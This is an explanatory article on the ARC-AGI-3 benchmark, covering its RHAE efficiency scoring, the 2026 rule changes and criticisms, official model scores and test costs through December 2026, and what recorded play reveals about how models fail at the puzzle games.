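The foundation scores AI systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions a system took on each level with the number a first-time human player needed in San Francisco. Learning also takes time and computing power, and involves the risk of losing progress. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes reducing all of these to a count of actions as an "opinionated decision".

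### From actions to a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* first scores each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squaring the result. A system that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people the baseline is the third-lowest count.

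The action count includes actions taken in failed attempts, but not thinking or tool use. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). A system that loses a level after 40 actions, restarts it and then wins in 20 more has a count of 61.

The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. The foundation thought this would make it too hard to distinguish near-human play from clearly worse play.

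The foundation also caps the score for each level, which limits what a system can gain by using fewer actions than people. The cap has been 1.15 since April 2026. Without it, a system that found a two-action loophole in a level with a baseline of 20 actions would have a ratio of 10, or 100 after squaring, and that level would outweigh all the others.

The cap of 1.15 on a level's score applies after the ratio is squared, though the Foundation's publications can be read either way. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it, but its cap is 1, so the order makes no difference. With a cap of 1.15, capping first would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32. The documentation's phrase "1.15x human baseline" would fit that reading, but the next sentence says that a system "can receive at most 1.15" for a level. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, also give 115% as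 the maximum level score, and the formula in *Witness* (2026), which borrows RHAE for a different set of puzzles, squares the ratio before capping it. A system reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The foundation scores each game by averaging its level scores, weighting each level by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so the last level makes up 29% of the score and the first about 5%. Early levels count for less because a system can sometimes pass them by luck.

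A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. In the documentation's example, a system that finishes four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The overall score is the plain average over all games.

In symbols, let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the system took. For a game with n levels, where S₁ to Sₙ are the level scores:

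S = min(1.15, (h/a)²) for a finished level, and 0 for an unfinished one

Weighted average = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Completion limit = (sum of the numbers of the finished levels) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Game score = the smaller of the weighted average and the completion limit

The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the foundation compared only the total number of actions in each game, five wasted actions on level 6 would affect the score more than all the actions on level 1.

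### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays a six-level game. It clears the first three levels, with increasing waste, and never gets past the fourth.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 | – | not finished | 0 | 0 |
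| Total | 21 | | | | 1.83 |

The game score is 1.83/21, or 8.7%. By plain completion the agent would have 50%, since it finished three of six levels.

Most of the difference comes from the weights and the wasted actions, and less from the squaring. The three finished levels are the easy ones and carry only 6 of the 21 points, so perfect play on them would have scored 28.6%. Counting the extra actions with the plain ratio lowers this to 14.3%, and squaring the ratio lowers it to 8.7%.

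Very different performances can also get the same score. An agent that finishes only the tutorial level of this game, in exactly the human number of actions, gets 1/21, or 4.8%. Another agent could get the same score by finishing all six levels with about 4.6 times the human number of actions on each. In the launch-day discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, the commenter famouswaffles complained about this and asked what use such a score was. Reporting the number of finished levels next to the score solves the problem. After the 2025 trial, ARC Prize promised to use separate terms for games completed, levels completed and score.

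### The cut-off at five times the human count

In official tests, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a person needs. The foundation introduced this limit to save money, because in early 2026 a full test of a frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Critics listed the cut-off among the rules they considered unfair. Chollet replied that it "makes basically no difference on the final score", because a model that needs so many actions would get hardly any credit anyway. This is right for a single level. A level completed in exactly five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%, and one that takes more actions would score less.

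But a model that is cut off also cannot play the later levels, which carry more weight. In an extreme case, a model might need six times the baseline to understand level 1 of a six-level game and then play the other five levels as efficiently as a person. It would score about 95% without the cut-off and 0 with it.

Chollet's reply was probably accurate for the models of March 2026, which rarely got far enough for the later levels to matter. The limits have some effect on the scores of stronger models. Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with pictures of the screen as input, and its score rose from 47.32 to 51.66 when they loosened the limits. They loosened the limits on actions and time together, so the effect of the action limit alone may be smaller.

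### How the rules changed

The foundation has revised the scoring twice since the trial version. In August 2025 it used the plain ratio of human to AI actions and weighted all levels equally. Even this version strongly favoured efficiency over progress. In the competition held with the trial, Tomas Engine, a program that crashed often, scored 3.70% by finishing one level in 79 actions. The map-keeping program by Rudakov and colleagues finished 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%.

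ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, sixteen days before the launch. It made further changes on 14 April, twenty days after the launch.

One of the April changes moved the baseline from the second-fastest person on each level to the median. The foundation had chosen the second-fastest person to get a strong human result without relying on a single outlier. It switched after finding a level where an early guess decided whether a player could still reach the shortest solution. Against such a demanding baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate a player's score.

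The difference can be large. If six people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 20, 24 and 30 actions, the old baseline is 12 and the new one is 20. A model that takes 24 actions would have scored 25% before the change and would score 69% after it.

The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It had noticed that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% for the game. The higher cap lets strong levels make up for a weak one, within limits. If a player gets the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and uses 25% more actions than the baseline on the sixth, the game score rises from 89.7% under the old cap to 100% under the new one.

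The completion limit was introduced with the higher cap. It holds a very fast player who finishes all but the last of six levels to at most 71%, the same maximum as under the old cap. Without the limit, that player could score 82%. As *Witness* notes, extra efficiency on one level can make up for slow play on another, but not for leaving a level unsolved.

A system can therefore score 100% under the new cap while taking more actions than people on some levels, though it must still finish every level. In a six-level game, a system that gets the maximum on levels 2 to 6 scores 100% however many actions it takes to finish level 1. In its April post, the foundation says that a system scoring 100% "beat every level of every environment" with at least the efficiency of the median human, which was true under the old cap but is not always true under the new one.

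According to the foundation, the two changes together moved scores by about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. On the same day, it replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If a system's score on the public games differs before and after 14 April, the cause may be the system, the scoring or the games. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing its program's score of 38.4% with an earlier result of 36% obtained under the same protocol.

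### Does squaring make the models look worse than they are?

Much of the criticism in launch week came from scaling01, an X user whose objections another user copied into the Hacker News discussion. One objection was that, because of the squaring, a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%.

Chollet replied in the discussion that the metric was meant to discount brute force and reward solving the harder levels. He called the formula "pretty standard, not a brand new thing", because it was modelled on a measure from robot navigation called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed SPL in 2018 for robots navigating to a target. A robot scores 0 if it fails to arrive; otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route it took.

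SPL is a good precedent for combining success and efficiency in one number, but it doesn't square the efficiency ratio or give later tasks more weight. A robot that takes twice the shortest route scores 50% under SPL, while a model that takes twice the human number of actions scores 25% under RHAE. RHAE is more lenient in one respect, because its baseline comes from people who also had to explore. SPL compares a robot with the shortest route, which the robot may have had no way of knowing.

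The scores at launch would have been low even without the squaring. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. An average of ratios can never be larger than the square root of the average of their squares, so without squaring the model would have scored at most about 6.1% (the square root of 0.0037), which is still far below any plausible human score.

The April changes kept the squaring. momom2, writing about the revised rules, objected that they still penalize performance below the human level "quadratically for no reason" and are therefore most informative for systems already close to it. The foundation did give a reason, which was to separate near-human play from inefficient play, but squaring also reduces detail at the bottom of the scale. A system that halves its actions from ten times the human number to five times raises its score on a level only from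 1% to 4%.

### Whose performance counts as 100%?

Scaling01 also objected that the baseline was the second-best person tested rather than an average person, and that the people tested had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet replied that the foundation had hired "regular folks", many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks compare models with people who have doctorates. He added that even the fastest participants had used far more actions than necessary and that most readers of the forum would do much better.

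His reply dealt with who the participants were, but the objection was also about which of them set the baseline. The second-fastest of about ten ordinary people is still a good player. The foundation also picked the second-fastest separately for each level, so matching the baseline throughout a game could mean keeping up with several people, each on a level they played well.

The switch to the median addresses most of this, but less so on the hardest levels. The foundation takes the median only of the people who completed the level, and if only two or three did, its method still gives the second-fastest. By ARC Prize's count, only two or three people finished each of five public games (bp35, sp80, g50t, ka59 and su15). The switch should therefore not have changed the baseline on the last levels of these games, which carry the most weight.

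Another of scaling01's complaints was that an AI at human level would score below 100%. The April changes reduce this problem but don't remove it. People are faster than the median on some levels and slower on others, and the cap means they can gain much less on the fast levels than they can lose on the slow ones. A player who needs half the baseline on one level and twice the baseline on another scores 115% and 25%, a plain average of 70%, though the player is no worse than typical.

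### Two percentages on different scales

Like The Decoder, scaling01 objected that the announcement scored humans (100%) and AI (less than 1%) on different scales, and tried to estimate what a person would score under the AI rules. If the median person solves about 60% of the puzzles and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-fastest person, their score would be 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 26.7%. Someone near the bottom, who solves 30% and takes three times as many actions, would score about 3%. The inputs were guesses, as scaling01 admitted about the 60%, and the formula ignores the level weights.

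The commenter Imnimo raised the same problem with Chollet by asking what an "AI" would score if it picked one of the human players at random for each game and repeated that person's actions. Imnimo argued that the scores of real AI systems were very hard to interpret without knowing whether the answer was 90% or 50%.

Data that ARC Prize released in April list how many levels each player completed in five public games (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33), each played by exactly ten people. The completion limit gives the highest score each person could have had. These maximum scores average 74% on ar25, 46% on ft09, 44% on ka59, 100% on r11l and 71% on vc33, or 67% across the five games. The real average must be lower, since many of the players took more actions than the baseline. Including the other public games would probably lower it further, because people finished these five more often than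 the rest.

The foundation has still not answered Imnimo's question directly. Its April post says the new rules raised human scores by half a point, which suggests the foundation has calculated them, but the post doesn't state them. Of the launch-week criticisms, this one matters most now that models score far above 1%.

### Is efficiency worth measuring?

Some critics rejected the comparison of action counts altogether. The Hacker News user theLiminator saw no reason why an AGI should have to learn from as few attempts as a person if it can reach the same result in less time. Another user, pptr, replied that they would choose a human surgeon who needs one operation to remove a brain tumour over a machine that needs ten.

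Which of them is right depends on how much a failed attempt matters. A thousand useless moves in a puzzle game do no harm, and a program that tests software can also fail often without much consequence. Failed attempts matter far more in surgery, or in an experiment that takes a month, and the ability RHAE measures is valuable in situations like these. RHAE doesn't measure how quickly or cheaply a system gets a result, because thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

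The short prompt given to both models and people doesn't mention efficiency either, so neither could learn from it that efficiency would be scored. But a person who wants to go on to the next paid game has some reason to avoid pointless moves, while a model has none unless it infers one.

The score does not distinguish between systems at the top of the scale. momom2 complained that the rules prevent anyone from measuring performance beyond the human level, and results on the public games have since confirmed this. Han and colleagues list three runs with a perfect 100.00, all by frontier models in specially built harnesses. In their own run, the model used 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135, but it would have received the same score if it had only matched the baseline on every level. *Witness* avoids this problem by also reporting uncapped scores and a comparison with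 the smallest possible number of actions.

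## Official model scores from March to December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation bases its official scores on the 55 semi-private games, never on the public ones. It tests commercial models as their makers offer them, without preparing them for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* compares this to testing a person who enters the testing centre for the first time, knowing nothing about the benchmark.

### How the foundation tests a model

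At launch, the foundation gave every model the same prompt of five short sentences, telling it to win and explaining that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

On each turn, the foundation's software sends the model the new grid as text, along with the current level number. The model reasons, with no limit on length, and then writes a reply that ends with an action. The software passes the action to the game and keeps the reply for the model to read on later turns, but it discards the private reasoning that came before the reply, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. A model that works out on turn 20 what a tile does has to write this in its reply, or it may have to work it out again on turn 21.

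This setup, the standard harness, provides no tools, so the model can't run code to search for a route or keep track of the grid. A company could still run its own tools behind its interface, where the foundation can't see them. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the foundation also doesn't tell models how it will score them or what they scored.

The foundation chose this bare setup because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

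The foundation stops a test early if the model has used five times the human baseline on a level, and in June 2026 it also announced a spending limit for each game. If a model's results are incomplete, the missing parts count as wrong, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

### The launch scores

The foundation tested four models for the launch in March and published revised scores in the April version of its technical report.

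| Model | Company | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.00% | 0.10% |

ARC Prize's announcement gave a score of 0.26% for "frontier AI", which matches GPT-5.4's score. The highest of the four scores was above 0.26%, and their average was 0.22%.

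Gemini's 0.37% equals about a fifth of the full score on one of the 55 games (0.0037 × 55 ≈ 0.20). In a game with six levels, the opening level makes up 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%. Gemini would have scored about the same by finishing only four opening levels as efficiently as the human baseline, or only 17 opening levels with twice as many actions as the baseline. Either way, it made little progress beyond the levels that the developers had made easy on purpose.

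The gaps between the models were even smaller. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was worth slightly more than one opening level.

### Why the order changed in April

Opus 4.6 went from third place to first after the foundation changed the human baseline used in scoring from the second-fastest player to the median player. The gap between these baselines varies widely by level, so the change helps some models more than others, depending on which levels they finished. Opus 4.6's score doubled. Because the formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions, doubling the score requires a baseline about 40% higher on the levels it finished, which is plausible.

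The new rules can't explain all the differences between the two columns, though. The median player is never faster than the second-fastest, and the new cap on a level's score is higher than the old one, so applying the new rules to an old run can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. But GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The foundation appears to have rounded the April figures to one decimal place, which could explain the drop if it rounded down.

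Grok's rise from 0.00% to 0.10% is harder to explain. An unfinished level scores zero under both sets of rules, so Grok must have finished at least one level. It must have done so very inefficiently for its original score to round to zero, and the baseline would then have had to grow at least threefold to produce the new score. It seems more likely that the foundation repeated the test or changed some of the games.

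This doesn't matter much for judging the models, because all of them had failed. A reader named Tre Smith made this point in a June reply to one of the foundation's posts, asking about the margin of error and suggesting treating every score below about 10% as zero.

### From 1.5% to 81.2%

The table shows only scores from the standard harness. The third column gives each score as the equivalent number of games, out of 55, finished at or above human efficiency. The last three scores come from Faisal's report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

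| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Worth in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 (revised score) | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 4.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 16.6 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 34.5 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 27.4 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 44.7 |
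| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 38.7 |

Scores hardly moved for the first two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. On 1 June the ARC Prize Foundation announced the first score above 1% in an X thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ("SOTA" means state of the art, here the highest score so far.) Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private games and 4.9% on the easier public ones.

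In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, five times the previous record, and became the first model to finish a whole game in the foundation's tests. On the day the model was released, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described the score as very high compared with other AI systems and very low compared with people. The score is three percentage points above what a model would get by playing all 55 opening levels perfectly and nothing else, which is 4.8% if every game has six levels.

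Fifteen days later, Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that the model finished five public games that no model had finished before. GPT-6 Astra doubled Opus 5's score in early September, and Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the end of the year.

In September, the foundation began reporting scores from a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which uses a company's own features for keeping a model's reasoning from turn to turn. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch story had mistakenly compared scores from different setups. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score from eight weeks earlier.

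Readers can easily make the same mistake with ARC Prize's main results table, because it lists only each model's best score, regardless of setup. The table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, compared with 81.2% with the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, about twice its score with the standard harness.

### Which models improved

The rapid progress was limited to a few companies. Several models from the autumn have very low scores in ARC Prize's results table: 5.81% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. These are each model's best scores, so their scores in the standard harness can't be higher. xAI's Grok models also improved more slowly, from 0.32% in July to 2.11% in August and 10.05% in September.

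Most of these models are good at grid puzzles, but some models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3, as the foundation had hoped. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but it scored well below Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, with 92.5% against 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

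The table also lacks ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 of its 38 entries between 9 June and 20 November. The entries without scores include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, three of Anthropic's strongest models. Fable 5 came out a month before GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's July score was a record only among the models the foundation had tested. If Fable 5 had been tested and scored 20%, for example, the sudden jump in July would look more like a steady climb that started in June.

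### What a test costs

Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize compares this with what it paid human participants, who received at least $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. By this calculation, Astra cost 37 times as much per game as a person.

The true gap is probably smaller, because participants averaged about six recorded attempts each rather than nine. At six attempts per session, the base pay of $115 or $140 comes to about $19 or $23 per attempt.

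Participants succeeded in 42% of attempts on the public games, so each finished game cost the foundation between $35 and $61 in pay, including the $5 bonus but not the cost of the testing centre and its staff. Even if Astra had finished all 55 games, each would have cost $475, or about eight times the higher figure. At $115 for 90 minutes, $475 would pay a participant for more than six hours, while the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

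The foundation also suggests comparing energy use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a whole session, or 0.067 cents per game. Comparing this with Astra's $475 would be misleading, because OpenAI's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. A fair comparison would require Astra's electricity use, which the foundation's post doesn't give.

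OpenAI lets customers choose how much a model reasons before it replies. The foundation tested Astra at six settings, and more reasoning did not make the test more expensive.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the test | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 |
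| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |

The setting with the most reasoning gave the best score at the lowest cost, probably because a model that reasons more before each action needs fewer actions. Each action requires another request to OpenAI's computers, and the software resends the model's accumulated notes with each request. A model that can't work out a level can keep taking actions, and adding to the cost, until it reaches the limit of five times the human baseline.

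Surprisingly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because of the standard harness. A model without private reasoning has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, it may reason briefly in private and lose that reasoning at the end of the turn. The published figures aren't enough to test this explanation.

The foundation had set itself a limit of $10,000 for testing each model. When Opus 4.8 exceeded it, the foundation announced the limit on spending per game. Astra's runs cost between two and a half and five times the $10,000 limit, so the foundation must have raised that limit or made an exception.

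A dollar limit can affect a model's score for reasons unrelated to how well it plays. If two models play equally well but one costs twice as much per word, that one reaches the limit after half as many turns. A price cut could then raise a model's score.

Even so, high scores became much cheaper. Opus 4.8 cost about $6,700 for each percentage point, and Astra about $420.

### A change of prompt in June

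The foundation rewrote the standard harness's prompt when it tested Opus 4.8. It had noticed that the GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". The software carries over only the reply, so these models had a record of their actions but not of their reasons or what they had learned. The new prompt explicitly states that the model can write notes in its reply to keep for later.

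The foundation did not retest the six models it had already scored, because this would have cost an estimated $40,000. The scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be lower than they would be under the current prompt. Anthropic's models were less affected, since the foundation observed the problem only in GPT and Gemini.

The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore reflects both a better model and a better prompt. The prompt probably contributed little to the rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. All the large jumps after 9 July occurred under the new prompt.

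### How fast the models improved

Verified scores mainly show how quickly models improved under nearly the same conditions. The foundation runs the tests itself on unpublished games and gives every company's model the same interface. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, less than eight months after the launch. Most of the rise came in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

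The level weights and the squaring make the progress look more sudden than it was. A model that finishes the first two levels of a six-level game with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 3.6%. If its successor finishes four levels with the same number of actions as the baseline, it scores 47.6%. The successor has finished twice as many levels with half as many actions relative to the baseline, but its score is 13 times as high. Between March and May, models may have been improving in ways that the score was too coarse to show.

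Differences in reasoning effort also affect the size of the jumps. The foundation had little time to test Opus 5 before its release and ran it only at the "high" setting. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 54.8% at "high". With both models at "high", Astra's lead is 25 points instead of 33, although the setting may not mean the same amount of thinking at both companies.

The number of games sets another limit on precision. If a model scored either 0 or 100% in every game, an overall score of 62.7% would have a standard error of

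√(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical amount by which the score would change if the foundation had happened to pick a different set of 55 similar games. In practice models also get intermediate scores, which makes the error smaller. It is still large enough to matter for close comparisons. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points, or the equivalent of six games. Both models played the same games, so part of the luck cancels out, but six games are a thin basis for saying which of them learns faster. The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% is far too large for luck of this kind to explain.

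Repeated testing also adds to the small risk that a company records the semi-private games. By September the foundation had run Astra at six settings in each of two setups. If a company trained later models on recorded games, nobody could tell from the scores alone.

### What caused the rise

The scores don't show why models improved. Each new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and the foundation can test only the finished product. Models may have become better at working out rules. They may also have become better at deciding what to write down, which matters a lot in a setup that deletes everything else. Astra's near-perfect score in the Provider Adapter, which gave the same model better access to its earlier reasoning, suggests that memory was a major obstacle. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games.

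Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reached about 50% or more, so a trick known to only one company is unlikely to explain the scores. All three could still have trained for this kind of task. They had good reason to, because by then they were reporting ARC-AGI results with their new models.

The foundation credited Opus 5's higher score to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before. The evidence for this is the text Opus 5 wrote while playing, not its score.

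## What recordings of play show about how models fail and succeed

When the ARC Prize Foundation tests a model on the public games, it records every action and the text the model wrote before taking it. Two models that both score below 1% may have failed for different reasons, and these recordings are the best evidence of those reasons.

### Three errors in 160 runs

In May 2026 the foundation reviewed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, about three per model on each of the 25 public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The foundation wrote a winning strategy for each game and had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. The agents then looked for patterns across games and between the two models, and a person checked the findings.

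ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of error. In the most common one, the model correctly noticed what an action does but didn't work out what the action is for. In the game cd82, the player uses a container of paint to reproduce a small picture in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth action that one button rotates the container, and had noticed by its sixth that another pours or dips paint. The solution is to turn the container the right way and then dip it. Opus never combined its two observations into this plan, and it scored 0%.

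In cn04, Opus had correctly worked out by action 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it. But it pursued the wrong goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap. By action 60 it was also following something in the top row of the screen that it mistook for a progress display.

The second error was mistaking a game for one from the model's training data, such as Tetris, Sokoban or Pong. GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, the maze with a figure in the corner, might be Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder quotes the model's description of a screen "with bricks at the top and a paddle", in which the central object might be the ball. ls20 has no bouncing objects, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on it.

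People make such comparisons too. One participant briefly mistook an object in bp35 for a Mario pipe. But the models often turned a slight resemblance into a theory of the whole game and wasted actions testing it.

The third error was learning the wrong lesson from a completed level. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level could be completed without knowing that. On level 2, Opus settled on clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

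Opus scored 2.04% on ka59. The first of the seven levels is worth at most 1/28 of the game, or 3.6%, so Opus must have earned about 57% of the credit for that level. This implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus needed only about a third more actions than the typical successful person, even though it misunderstood how the game worked. Half of the human players also got no further than level 1.

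The foundation's other example is ar25, where two objects move as mirror images of each other. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level. On the second, at action 227, it discovered that it could move the mirror line, but it then began following imaginary rules about punching holes.

The foundation's two accounts of how Opus 4.7 got through that first level differ. According to the May analysis, Opus recognised the mirrored movement by action 4. In June, ARC Prize wrote that it had needed 136 actions of trial and error and "never verbalized the rule". The two accounts may describe different runs. But the run in the May analysis scored only 0.15%, which in a game of six to ten levels means that Opus used more than three times as many actions as the human baseline on level 1, even if it understood the mirroring by action 4.

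### One model too certain, the other undecided

According to the foundation, Opus 4.7 was better at quickly working out what individual actions do, but it tended to adopt a false rule and keep acting on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, so it was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but it never committed to this interpretation.

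The foundation describes the difference in terms of compression, meaning the reduction of many observations to one rule. Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all.

The comparison is flawed because the two models played under different conditions. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the normal tests, so the foundation reran it in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. A model that has to describe its interpretations will probably produce more of them, so some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision may come from the analysis mode.

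### What changed over the summer

In the recordings from June and July, models get further before they fail. Opus 4.8 worked out the mirror rule of ar25 by the fifth frame and cleared the level in 24 actions. In dc22 it recognized by frame 30 that switches connect the parts of a maze, and it cleared three levels. Opus 4.7 had spent 295 actions and 17 restarts on dc22 without identifying which object it controlled. The foundation thought Opus 4.8 saw objects and systems where Opus 4.7 saw pictures, though Opus 4.8 still committed to a wrong intermediate goal.

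In July, GPT-5.6 Sol became the first model to finish a whole game in the foundation's tests. In notes quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the foundation attributes Sol's success to working out what kind of situation it was in before trying to win. The foundation also says that Sol, unlike earlier models, almost always identified the main mechanics.

In an example from the notes, Sol played lp85, a game in which tiles move along tracks and loops. Sol inferred that the horizontal tracks move independently, so it could park one tile a step to the right while a vertical loop moved another tile past it. It used this fact to solve a problem several moves ahead, while Opus 4.7 had failed to combine two simple facts in cd82. According to the foundation, Sol failed only later, when a level required a longer chain of reasoning than it could turn into a working plan.

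Two weeks later, Opus 5 finished five public games that no other model had finished, and it played four of them at or above the human level of efficiency, The Decoder reports.

### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and more compact.

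One of the notes comes from s5i5, a game with mechanisms that the player can lengthen and shorten:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The numbers attached to the verbs are colours. Astra planned to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. The order matters because the plan changes the colour-8 mechanism twice. Another note listed the screen coordinates of the controls for such operations. In wa30, where the player carries things, Astra's notes gave the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

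These notes contain what a player needs to predict the next screen: the current state, what each control does, and a sequence of actions with an expected result. Opus 4.7's reasoning in cd82 included what each control does but no plan that used this information. Compact notes also suit the standard harness, which keeps only a model's replies.

The foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It later added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs are better evidence that Astra had a working model of the game than a description in words would be, because a program with a wrong rule makes wrong predictions. However, this evidence is about Astra with tools, which the human participants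 didn't have.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, the setup that preserves a model's reasoning between actions, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation measured both figures at the maximum reasoning setting and has not published comparable ones for the standard harness.

On a level with a baseline of 100 actions, using 51.7% fewer means finishing in about 48. Squaring the ratio of the baseline to the actions used would give a score of 429% for that level, but the scoring rules cap it at 115%. The published score therefore does not reflect most of Astra's advantage over the typical person.

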